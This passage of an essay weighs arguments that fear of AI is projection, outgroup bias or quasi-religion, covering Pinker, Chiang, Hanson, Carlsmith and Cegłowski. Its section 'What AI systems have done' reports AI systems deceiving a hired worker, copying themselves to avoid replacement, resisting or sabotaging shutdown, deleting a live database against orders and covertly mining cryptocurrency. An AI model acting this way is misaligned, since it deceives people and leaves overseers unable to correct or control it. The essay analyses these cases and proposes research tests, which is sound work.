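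The quarrel became personal in September 2026. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, complained on social media that Pinker had said, or helped others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) denied making personal attacks and distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person. Neither man describes the 2015 essay quite accurately. Pinker never wrote "only", and he gave arguments alongside the diagnosis, but his remark about what the techno-prophets' silence tells us was about the prophets themselves.

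In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander disputed a different part of Pinker's case, the view that intelligence is not a quantity a machine can simply have more of. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and cited research in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' test scores. Pinker's reassurances of 2015 relied heavily on slow progress, which would leave people "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". That part of his case has aged badly, but his separation of goals from intelligence has not, and Pinker (2026) continued the argument in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

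The diagnosis fails because it fits confidence about AI as well as it fits fear. A man who takes his own dominance for granted might fear the machine as a rival, but he might just as easily assume that he will always be in charge of it. Someone could call LeCun's confidence alpha-male psychology on the same evidence.

### Chiang's devil

Like Pinker, Ted Chiang, the science fiction writer whose story became the film *Arrival*, saw the fear of AI as projection, but he attributed it to the technology industry rather than to men. His essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), began with an example from Elon Musk in which an AI built to pick strawberries keeps improving itself until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields and wipes out humanity as a side effect. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, and suggested that so many technologists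 may take it seriously because they already know technology companies that behave this way. Startups, in his account, try to grow exponentially, crush their competitors and let nobody stop them.

Chiang argues that the strawberry-picker lacks insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. Corporations lack it too. The people who run them are capable of it, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that technologists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

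Chiang considered a more cynical explanation, that technology companies spread the fear to distract the public from what they do with its data. He rejected it because Mark Zuckerberg, who had the most to gain from such a distraction, was complacent about AI. Chiang thought the fears were "probably genuine" but did not reflect a real threat. He took them as evidence that technologists could not imagine moderation as a virtue.

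He gave only a few lines of evidence for that last point. He wrote that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could as easily imagine a kindly genie or a mathematician lost in theorems. He added that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, which had taught itself to play Go better than any human, were no use in the physical world, and that a robot that could scramble eggs in somebody's kitchen was still a long way off.

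### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered within weeks in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on Slate Star Codex. He accepted the resemblance but said it had an ordinary cause. Companies, hypothetical AIs and evolution all optimise, meaning that they push hard towards one measure of success and neglect whatever it leaves out. Things that work in the same way will look alike, which is no reason to think that one of them is imaginary. Thinking so, he wrote, would be like noticing how much a fusion power plant resembles a star and concluding that nobody will ever build one.

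He then responded, as a psychiatrist, to Chiang's claim that Silicon Valley as a whole was projecting. He is reluctant to say that a patient is projecting unless he knows the patient very well, because he has so often seen people get this wrong. For example, a woman says she thinks her husband hates their children, and an amateur tells her that she must hate them herself and can't admit it. It then turns out that the husband is abusing them.

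Alexander then parodied the argument. He wrote that physicists believe in black holes because star physicists suck up all the university funding, which leads them to imagine stars that suck up everything around them. They believe in chain reactions, he continued, because the Manhattan Project was one, and Watson and Crick came up with two intertwined molecules because they worked closely together. All three theories are true, and he found the resemblances in a few minutes. A clever writer could find such a resemblance whether or not the danger was real, so the likelihood ratio in the senator's calculation is close to 1 and her estimate should stay where it was.

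Alexander's post does not establish whether AI is dangerous, as several of his commenters complained. He told one of them that he would answer Chiang's object-level argument when Chiang made one, and the commenter replied that Chiang already had, in the lines about the genie and the mathematician. Another reader objected to those lines on the grounds that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it would be odd to assume that most of them are safe to live with. Chiang later made a fuller case in a *New Yorker* article against the idea that AI systems could keep designing better versions of themselves without end. Unlike a psychological diagnosis, that case can be refuted. Olsen summarises the article in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

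### Where the worry began

Alexander's last objection was that the worry began outside Silicon Valley, with Bostrom at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did.

The record supports him, and it goes back further than he traced it. Besides Turing's 1951 prediction, Wiener, who taught at MIT, compared a learning machine to a genie that is under no obligation to make the decisions its owners would have made. The comparison is in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book from the early 1950s that Pinker himself quotes. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided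 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In a review that credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with raising the standard, Brundage (2015) wrote that as late as the early 2010s the subject was mostly confined to conference papers, edited volumes and books by journalists. Russell said in the 2020 conversation that he had not invented these risks himself, and had read about them during a sabbatical in the work of people outside his field.

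Yudkowsky moved his research institute to Silicon Valley in 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel became one of its main donors. Omohundro wrote his 2008 paper at a small company in Palo Alto. So although the argument did not start in Silicon Valley, people there helped develop and fund it well before Musk took it up.

Chiang asked why so many *technologists* find the strawberry story convincing when most people don't. The fear is too old for startup culture to have created it, but an idea can begin with a mathematician in Massachusetts and still spread in California for bad reasons, so his answer to this narrower question may be right. The best evidence against it is in his own essay. "Move fast and break things" was Facebook's motto, and Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, was not worried. If the same culture produced Musk's alarm and Zuckerberg's calm, it doesn't explain either of them very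 well.

### Was Chiang writing about AI at all?

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. A commenter called komponisto summed up Chiang's argument as the claim that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that technology billionaires think AI is dangerous. On that reading, the essay is not an argument against AI risk. It would even somewhat weaken Chiang's case if such dangers were imaginary, since he complains that corporations already pose them. Journalists read the essay the same way at the time, and the full headline of Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) gave the cause as predatory capitalism.

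I think the commenters are right about most of the essay. Chiang spends far more space on Uber's car loans and Google's market power than on computers. But he also wrote that the fears do not reflect a real threat, and nothing he says about capitalism supports that claim. Without it, this would be a good essay about companies, and Alexander would have had little reason to attack it.

The comparison between corporations and AI is also older than Chiang, and people worried about AI have often used it to support their concern. Wiener called corporations machines of flesh and blood, and warned that people who hand their decisions to either kind of machine must be careful what they ask of it. Russell told Pinker that the fossil fuel industry works like an algorithm maximising a badly chosen objective, and that it has already outwitted the rest of humanity. He borrowed the idea from the inventor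 Danny Hillis, and took it as evidence that the concern about AI is real. Pinker thought the simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has made them pay for the damage. Whether the resemblance counts for or against AI risk therefore depends on what one already thinks of AI.

### What AI systems have done

When Pinker and Chiang first made their charges, nobody could check them against a machine capable of planning, but now people can to some extent. Quanta Magazine's essay revives the charge of projection for current systems and goes back to the transcripts of two famous tests. In one, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to get past a captcha and told him that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had told the model to hire a human and had given it an account and a false name, though Harari has told this as a story about an AI that learned to manipulate people.

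The other test, by the safety group Apollo Research, bears more directly on survival. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to found modern AI, told a London audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server after learning that it would be replaced, and that it really didn't want people to shut it down. The researchers had told the model to advance renewable energy at all costs, and that nothing else mattered. They then let it find an email saying that the company was replacing it because the company no longer cared about renewable energy. The email also explained how the model might copy itself.

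These details support Pinker's view. The model showed no sign of a will to live until people had given it a goal and insisted on it in extreme terms. Hundreds of millions of people close a chat window every day and meet no resistance, much as LeCun said of the robot that has delivered its coffee. But the transcript also supports Omohundro's view, because nobody gave the model survival as a goal. It copied itself to pursue a goal about energy policy, as instrumental convergence predicts for a system that holds firmly to a goal. Hinton made this argument when Quanta's writer asked whether he thought the model had a survival instinct.

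The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who cites Chiang with approval in the same essay, isn't persuaded. She says that a person asked to fetch a coffee doesn't start by gathering all the world's resources. That is true, but people have many other goals and a lifetime of training in what others will put up with, and the dispute is about whether AI systems have an adequate substitute. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo makes the deeper objection that only a system that must constantly maintain its own body can care about anything, so survival could never be a mere subgoal. He may be right about caring, but the coffee robot doesn't need to care about anything to press the button.

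Other tests have produced more striking results. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online research summary, lists a shutdown resistance rate above 90 per cent for xAI's Grok 4 and sabotage of a shutdown mechanism by OpenAI's o3. Given the Apollo case, it would be unwise to read much into these results without the exact instructions the models received.

Incidents outside such tests are harder to blame on a leading prompt. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. It went well beyond its task but gained no power by doing so, which looks more like recklessness than an attempt to gain power. Around the turn of 2026 a team at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent in training had opened a hidden connection to an outside server and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being prompted to do either.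 This is closer to what Omohundro described, but it is hard to tell whether the agent was seeking money and computing power to pursue a further goal or had picked up the behaviour by chance.

Another difficulty for the biological argument is that language models learn by imitating text written by humans, who did evolve, including memoirs of ambition and stories about robots that refuse to die. Zador and LeCun reasoned that AI systems would lack a survival instinct because they had not evolved, but a model could pick up some alpha-male psychology from this text. To separate such imitation from reasoning about how to achieve a goal, researchers could give a model the same shutdown notice under many different goals, including urgent ones, trivial ones and some that shutdown would serve. A model that reasons about how to achieve its goal should resist only when shutdown gets in the way, while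 one that is imitating a familiar story might resist regardless.

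## The charge of outgroup bias: Robin Hanson and his critics

### One factor

Pinker and Chiang thought that people who fear AI see themselves in it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks they see it as a stranger and react as people often do to strangers. He believes this outgroup bias, a tendency to think worse of those seen as "them" than of those seen as "us", explains more of the AI dispute than any other single factor.

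Hanson came to this view through about a dozen long conversations on AI risk, which he recorded in 2023 after hearing that AI experts and skilled forecasters could discuss the subject at length without their estimates moving closer together. His guests included the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson (2023) concluded that his best one-factor model of the disagreement was that "some of us 'other' the AIs more". In other words, to predict someone's opinions on AI risk from a single fact, he would ask how strongly that person sides with humans against AIs.

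Hanson lists the opinions he found together in people who are more partial to humans. They expect AIs to differ more from us in values and ways of thinking, and to change faster once they exist. They expect AIs to be more selfish and deceptive, and better at uniting for a violent revolution. They place less moral value on whatever AIs might experience. They also think better of humans, believing that human values change slowly and for good reasons, and that humans are peaceful out of goodwill. Hanson disagrees with them on nearly every point. In a note added to the post the same day, he wrote that the correlations among these views are the evidence that partiality drives them, since the correlations would otherwise be puzzling.

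### An instinct applied to the wrong case

Hanson explains the bias by evolution. In *Fertile Factions*, another blog post, he calls a faction fertile if its members carry more of your genes or memes (ideas and habits that pass from mind to mind) than other people do. Ethnic groups, religions and professions are examples. Favouring such a group can spread your genes and memes, so natural selection can favour the habit. But it can't favour backing your own generation against later ones, because they carry your genes and memes too. Hanson supposes that people generalised from many useful loyalties to a simple rule of siding with whoever is most like them.

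Hanson argues that the rule fails when a population expands into new territory. If the people of Earth forbade anyone to leave, in case settlers in space one day outnumbered them, they would be guarding against their own descendants. He thinks opposing AI is the same mistake. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, he calls future AIs "literally our descendants". His reasons are that for at least ten thousand years culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has, and that AIs will inherit laughter, music, law and much else from human culture.

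Our ancestors rarely had a chance to help descendants beyond their great-grandchildren, so evolution gave us no instinct to favour distant and peculiar ones. In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson says that AIs set off an older fear of powerful strangers instead. He thinks "hate" and "intolerance" are fair words for the result.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, objects that Hanson conflates cultural and genetic inheritance. One commenter on Hanson's blog pointed out that evolution also gave humans a fear of predators, parasites and hostile tribes. The right instinct toward AIs depends on how they behave, and treating them as grandchildren would be a mistake if they behave like parasites. Another commenter noted that artificial minds might share none of our memes, in which case promoting such minds would wipe our memes out.

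These objections are strong because they use Hanson's own standard. An AI that had absorbed human love and law would be a descendant in his sense, and people worried about AI would have much less to fear from it. But they doubt that training will reliably produce such an AI, so Hanson's evolutionary argument assumes an answer to the question in dispute. He also grants that the fear of difference often makes sense, because people find it harder to predict and rely on things they understand poorly. To that extent the fear is a response to a real danger, and a debunking argument would have to trace it to a cause unrelated to that danger.

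### Hanson's reasons about AI itself

Hanson has also made many arguments about AI systems themselves, some of which predate his charge of outgroup bias. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he argued that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, since people would understand the problem better later.

Hanson gave his fullest case in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an April 2023 essay in Quillette. He expects many organisations to supply many competing AIs and to shape them to fit jobs that humans do now, which should make them think and act roughly as humans do. He also expects companies to test them constantly, because most mistakes hurt the companies and their customers. In his view, the worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which seldom threaten the rest of the world.

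Hanson also doesn't think that kindness keeps humans from robbing one another. Working adults could get together, kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because one successful grab would make it easier to carry out another, in which they could be the victims. He thinks the same incentives should restrain AIs.

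Hanson's last argument is that human values have changed enormously and will go on changing, perhaps faster, whether or not anyone builds AI. Our biological descendants will probably hold views we would dislike, and they will displace us from power. He asks why anyone should mind this more if those descendants are AIs.

In August 2023 Hanson wrote that AIs were at least decades away from replacing humans at most job tasks. That forecast now looks much too slow, but his argument about law and competition doesn't depend on it. His doubts also don't depend on his diagnosis of outgroup bias. He says that even if he felt far more partial to humans, he would still have thought it too early for strong regulation, because an early catastrophe would require too many unlikely things to happen together.

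### Carlsmith's reply

The most careful answer came from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge roughly like this:

1. The worried fear future AIs more than future humans, because they think AIs are more likely to kill people and seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. Both of those beliefs are false.
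3. So the greater fear of AIs is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

The charge depends on the second step, which is the sceptics' side of the original dispute. As with Lewis's bank balance, a person has to check that step before calling the extra fear arbitrary. Even if the step is correct, it doesn't establish outgroup bias, because the worried could have made an honest mistake about AI that had nothing to do with group loyalty.

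Carlsmith thinks Hanson argues too little for that step. Training AIs to be useful in a human economy may not give them human values, and a workplace full of well-behaved AIs would look much the same whether or not it did. Law restrains people partly because no group can overpower all the rest. Hanson assumes that law would still protect humans when AIs held most of the hard power.

It is also reasonable to fear some differences. If Bob likes murdering people and is about to become powerful, fearing him isn't prejudice. Carlsmith adds that the usual remedies for prejudice appeal to a shared trait, such as being a person or being able to suffer, so applying them requires knowing who has that trait. We eat apples and own laptops without apology because we think we know that they lack such traits. Nobody yet knows whether a given AI will have them.

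He also denies that the leading worriers about AI are prejudiced against minds made of silicon. Yudkowsky and those who think like him are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs, if AIs can be happy or suffer. A person can want a being, such as a tiger, to be treated well without wanting to be at its mercy, and most people feel this way about tigers.

Carlsmith takes the argument about drifting human values more seriously. If Hanson is right that our descendants, left alone, would come to want things we would find worthless even after careful reflection, then anyone who cares how the future goes has reason to worry about future humans too, and no less reason to worry about AIs. Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad of whatever process gave it its values, including a being devoted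 to causing suffering. He would rather ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad of how values changed. Aristotle would be, if reasoning could have brought him to see that slavery is wrong. But Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he says that reason had little to do with the change.

Carlsmith still concedes a good deal to Hanson. He feels uneasy about anyone trying to control the values of future people, and thinks Hanson is right to connect that unease with the control of AIs. He says that people who work on AI risk pay too little attention to the conflict between controlling AIs and treating them well, and worries that humanity will get the treatment of digital minds horribly wrong. Hanson describes the plans of people worried about AI risk as brainwashing. Carlsmith says the word doesn't fit choosing which of two possible minds to create, but admits in a footnote that modern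 training reshapes a system that already exists, which is much closer to what Hanson has in mind.

### One bloc or many

A reader of the essay thought Carlsmith had missed part of the charge, which psychologists call outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to see the members of another group as more alike than they are. The commenter argued that many AI takeover stories make this error by treating all AIs as one side. Clever people don't gang up on everyone else, because they don't think of themselves as a team and have little to gain from being one. In a well-known takeover story by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, "Alex" refers to both one copy of an AI model and all the copies together. If the copies have separate interests, a violent plot becomes hard to organise, because each new recruit might report it and an AI trained to catch deception has no special reason to side with the deceivers.

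Another reader answered that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably on the humans' side. If few are, the lack of a formal alliance may make little difference to the humans.

The accusation of bias raises the question of whether AIs would act together. Copies of one model have the same training and could share the same fault, unlike clever people, who have different parents, educations and ambitions. Their goals determine whether they would cooperate. Copies that each pursue a high score for themselves are rivals, but copies that all pursue the same state of the world are allies, and they hardly need to conspire because each can predict what the others will do. Humans could also lose out to AIs that compete with one another, as Africans did when bitterly competing European powers divided up their continent. Hanson's point still weakens stories that need a secret and perfectly unified plot,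 and researchers could test it by giving copies of a model the chance to report one another.

### What correlated beliefs can show

The correlations Hanson noticed are the only part of his diagnosis that resembles data. He didn't measure them, but formed his impressions of people's partiality and of their other views from the same conversations. Those impressions could still be accurate.

Take 100 people and ask them whether AIs are likely to deceive us, and whether AIs' values are likely to change quickly once the systems are in use. Half of the people believe that AI minds will be very unlike ours. Each of these has an 80 per cent chance of answering yes to either question, while each of the others has a 20 per cent chance. Apart from that belief, nothing connects the two answers. On average they come out like this:

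| | Values will change quickly | They won't |
|---|---|---|
| AIs will deceive us | 34 | 16 |
| They won't | 16 | 34 |

If the two opinions were unrelated, there would be 25 people in each cell. Instead, the opinions have a correlation of 0.36, even though nobody in the example is biased. If the halves were divided by a dislike of outsiders, with the same percentages, the table would be the same. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore 1, so the correlation gives no reason to prefer either.

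Choosing the guests for a debate can also create a correlation between opinions that are unrelated in the public. Suppose the argument for AI risk has two steps, and each member of the public has a 50 per cent chance of accepting each, independently. A quarter accept both and are worried. A host who wants a balanced discussion invites 60 worried people and 60 others. All the worried guests accept both steps, and the others split evenly, with 20 accepting only the first step, 20 only the second and 20 neither. Of the 80 guests who accept the first step, 75 per cent accept the second, compared with 50 per cent of the 40 who reject the first.

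Hanson's best evidence is what he reports about people's views of humans, because thinking that AI minds will be alien doesn't obviously commit anyone to thinking that human peace rests on goodwill. But someone who believes that goodwill keeps the peace has a reason to fear powerful beings that may have none, a reason Hanson lacks because he credits law and competition. So an opinion that he counts as a symptom of partiality may be one of the premises behind the fear of AI.

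To separate the explanations, researchers would need to measure people's partiality without asking whether AI is dangerous, and to ask separately how alien they expect AI minds to be. In the simplest case, where one factor does all the work, the share of worried people in each group would be:

| | If the premise does the work | If partiality does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Partial to humans, expects alien minds | 80% | 80% |
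| Partial to humans, expects familiar minds | 20% | 80% |
| Impartial, expects alien minds | 80% | 20% |
| Impartial, expects familiar minds | 20% | 20% |

Only the two middle rows tell the explanations apart, and they contain the people least likely to turn up in a public debate.

Hanson acknowledges that causation can run both ways. Partiality might make people expect alien minds, in which case comparing people who share that expectation would hide the influence of partiality. Or the expectation might produce the partiality. *A moral Turing test*, a study of how people judge moral reasoning written by AI, discusses the suggestion that people class AI as an outgroup because they see it as fundamentally different from humans and lacking morality. Researchers could learn more by showing everyone new evidence that a system thinks much as humans do, or that it doesn't, and seeing whether partial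 people respond differently.

### Studies that measure partiality

People do seem to be biased against machines that are otherwise like humans. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues showed participants photographs of a person, but told some of them that the photograph showed an advanced humanoid robot. People felt less comfortable about interacting with the supposed robot. In later experiments, participants denied that robots indistinguishable from humans could have things like consciousness or a soul, because they believed the robots lacked biological origins.

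This supports Hanson's claim that the bias exists, but it is less clear that the bias makes people afraid. In the final experiment, participants who read about robots working in dangerous places became more inclined to deny that the robots could understand being harmed. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to how people play down the minds of animals they eat. Someone who reasons like that might well conclude that AI is only a tool, as many sceptics believe, so the bias could explain complacency as easily as fear.

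The most direct evidence for Hanson comes from Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Substratism*. Substratism is their name for giving AIs less moral weight because they are made of silicon and wires instead of flesh and blood. In five studies with 2,129 participants, they developed an eight-question scale to measure it and found that people who scored higher also tended to see AI as more of a threat. Hanson would predict this correlation, and the scale measures partiality separately from perceived threat, but the correlation does not show which attitude came first.

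They also found little or no correlation between substratism and other prejudices. By contrast, Caviola and colleagues, in *The moral standing of animals* (2019), found that speciesism, the similar bias against animals, does correlate with other prejudices. If the fear of AI came from a general habit of favouring one's own kind, as Hanson's evolutionary story suggests, people who look down on machines would probably look down on other outsiders too. Hanson could reply that the gap between humans and AIs is so wide that it triggers the habit in almost everybody.

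According to a summary of the research by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted by O'Toole (2026) in *Word*, participants would rather protect one biological human than about 1,000 exact digital copies of humans. This can look like an enormous bias, but the copies matter equally only if they feel what the originals feel. Participants may have doubted that they would, whatever the instructions said, in which case their choice would reflect doubt about the copies' consciousness rather than a preference for biological humans.

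An older survey collected nearly everything the test needs. For *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) asked 300 Americans about substratism, how much humans and AIs overlap, and whether AIs threaten people's resources and safety. Substratism was one of the strongest predictors of how much moral consideration people would give AIs. In the three main analyses, perceived threat was not a significant predictor after controlling for substratism and the other factors. Rerunning the analysis with perceived threat as the outcome would show whether partial people are more afraid of AIs than impartial people who see the same overlap.

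All of these participants were members of the public, whereas Hanson was diagnosing people who had thought about AI for years. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. He found that their opinions clustered into two views, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Hanson's model implies that people worried about AI should place a low value on AIs' experiences. Field asked whether some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about. The answers barely correlated with the rest of the cluster. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 4.29 among AI safety researchers, 3.29 among academics and 3.21 among people in industry.

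Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the difference could be due to chance. But it is the opposite of what Hanson predicted, and it fits what Carlsmith says about Yudkowsky's circle. The worried people Hanson talked to may have been more dismissive, or he may have mistaken their wish to control AIs for a lack of concern for them.

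### A fondness for strange minds

Hanson's diagnosis works better as an explanation of a different disagreement, about how bad it would be for AIs to replace humans. He expects AIs eventually to dominate the economy and displace humans from the centre of civilisation, perhaps peacefully. Many people who worry about AI risk would call that a permanent loss of human control, while Hanson compares it to having children. How much someone minds being replaced may well depend on how partial they are to humans, but that partiality is a matter of values and need not rest on any false belief. It has much less bearing on whether the AIs will kill anyone, which a perfectly impartial person would still need to know.

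A critic could also explain Hanson's calm by his temperament. He opens the *Mind Children* essay by regretting that the world has been so timid about nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and that science fiction's promises have not come true. Perhaps he likes novelty so much that he underrates its dangers. This would explain his opinions, from his trust in competition to his expectation that AIs will be familiar enough, just as well as partiality explains his opponents' views. There is a little evidence for it. Pauketat and Anthis found that science fiction fans gave AIs more moral consideration, though people who scored high on openness to experience did not.

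Hanson raises a version of this himself. He writes that he is on the autistic spectrum and that this probably makes him more tolerant of deviant ways of thinking, as he supposes it did Alan Turing, but that it doesn't obviously make him wrong. He is right, and people worried about AI can likewise say that a fear of difference doesn't obviously make them wrong. Turing's example also gives Hanson little support, since Turing expected machines to take control.

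The diagnosis doesn't fit Hanson perfectly either. In a later interview about his essay on cultural drift (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 235*), he describes how quickly people change their values about work, family and death, and asks how far anyone can trust the winners' stories about why each change was good. Someone who simply loved novelty would be unlikely to ask that. His question also makes it harder to see why he is so relaxed about AIs whose values would drift with even less human influence.

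## The charge that AI risk is a substitute religion or ideology

Hanson blamed an instinct that almost everyone shares, while other critics blame a community. In their view, people come to fear AI much as others join a church, and they stay afraid because of what the community gives them. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose main charge is about financial motives, also calls this community a cult.

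### Strangers in robes

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and caustic critic of his own industry, made the best-known version of the charge at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016. *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of the talk on his website Idle Words, is subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He asked his audience to imagine strangers at the door in funny robes, who say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and humanity must prepare. Someone who takes what he calls the inside view asks how they know, weighs their answers, and after an hour may find their case ironclad. Someone who takes the outside view looks at the robes, the remote compound and the way they all speak in unison, and concludes that they are a cult, even if their case seems ironclad.

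Cegłowski openly defends judging an idea by the people who hold it, and his defence is more reasonable than it sounds. When he lived in Vermont, he used to listen to a radio show about fringe theories while driving home at night, and he would arrive terrified or pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He borrows a remedy from Scott Alexander, who noticed as a young man that every crackpot history he read convinced him, and so did every rebuttal. Because the histories contradicted one another, Alexander stopped trusting his own sense of conviction. Someone who finds true and false arguments about equally convincing learns little from being convinced (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), so he has to look for other evidence.

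People who wear robes and announce visits from UFOs have a bad record, so the robes are evidence against what they say. For Cegłowski's comparison to work, the AI risk movement must have features that accompany error just as reliably. He says its members multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities and give one another more credit the more outlandish their ideas are. He calls the belief a religion that even atheists can hold, because they imagine building God instead of believing in him from the start. In his description, the machine is all-powerful and all-knowing, everyone must act now, and the believers need money. He also counts four routes to immortality, one of which is a backup kept by whoever runs the simulation we may be living in.

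Most of these features would also be present if the danger were real. A city that needs flood defences needs money soon, and a machine able to overpower humanity would have to be very powerful. The promise of immortality is better evidence for the charge, because the argument that a machine might resist being switched off doesn't depend on it. But that promise is more typical of AI enthusiasts than of people worried about AI. Cegłowski's own example is Ray Kurzweil, an optimist who expects never to die.

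Cegłowski claims both that the belief in AI risk is false and that the believers are unreliable, and he argues for the two separately. He gives eleven object-level arguments against the belief. One is that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, so a cleverer mind may not be able to make people do what it wants. Another is that Cegłowski's brilliant roommate mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft, so intelligence need not bring ambition. He also argues that engineers can't even build a secure webcam, so they won't manage to write reliable ethics into a machine that keeps redesigning itself. This argument supports the other side, because people who worry about AI risk agree with it and worry partly for that reason. Cegłowski also thought that a trained network could be improved only by retraining it on more data. That argument is weaker now that AI systems write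 most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research.

Cegłowski also called AI risk string theory for programmers, "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That was fair in 2016. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the line in June but left out "given our current technology", although researchers had by then run many of the experiments he had said were missing.

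Cegłowski's talk opens with an example that counts against the outside view. In 1945 somebody at Los Alamos asked whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists calculated whether nitrogen nuclei could sustain the reaction and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Anyone who had dismissed the question because it resembled old prophecies of the world ending in flames would have been right by luck. Cegłowski explains that the physicists understood the laws involved, whereas he thinks the study of the mind is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. That is an equally good reason to distrust confident predictions of catastrophe and of safety.

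*The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council, drops the inside view altogether. Thelot argues that because the warnings resemble older apocalypses, they matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This is a pure case of the genetic fallacy, since a warning can resemble an ancient myth and still describe a real danger, as flood warnings do.

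### The TESCREAL family tree

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres also compare the movement to a religion, but their main charge is about where its ideas came from. In a 2024 paper they group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman machines and new kinds of mind spreading through space. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine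 that can do most of what people can) come from Anglo-American eugenics, and that many of the eugenicists' prejudices persist among the people building it.

The charge therefore mainly targets people who want to build AGI. But in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces fear of AI to the same origins as enthusiasm for it, and other writers now use this history against AI safety research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) relies on it to argue that the field has deep ties to eugenics and that the humanity it wants to save excludes Black people.

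The historical part of the charge has some truth to it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would fit under nearly every letter of TESCREAL, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence by selecting embryos. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical reply, Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that insiders no longer see. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Andreessen thinks that delay will kill people, yet both assume that human minds are nothing special and that AI will largely decide the future, much as Republicans and Democrats share assumptions that a medieval peasant would notice.

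Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without caring for transhumanism, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of these movements. Tracing concern about AI to these movements also fits the dates poorly, since Turing and Wiener voiced it decades before anyone founded rationalism or effective altruism.

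Tracing the fear of AI to its intellectual origins, however accurately, wouldn't show that the fear is mistaken. Galton, Pearson and Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but the correlation coefficient still works. Influences that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share also can't explain why Yudkowsky is afraid and Andreessen isn't. The same method can be used against anyone, including the critics, because the habit of exposing political hopes as disguised religion has its own origins in twentieth-century theology.

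Torres does not deny the danger. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it. The charge is about where the ideas came from and what sort of people hold them. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some AI ethics researchers think these origins undermine both the moral and the intellectual legitimacy of the field. The moral objection is the stronger one. People who inherit a view of which lives matter may well fund the wrong things, and critics can reasonably ask why a wealthy donor worries about extinction before biased software that will never be used on him.

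Brennan thinks the disagreement is really about facts, because anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will put it ahead of climate change, almost regardless of their philosophy. Whether this is right depends on the probability they assign. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, which is an emergency under any ethical view. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000, fewer than malaria kills in a week, and only someone who gives great weight to unborn generations would put it first. Most people who worry about AI risk give figures much closer to 10 per cent, so Brennan is right about them.

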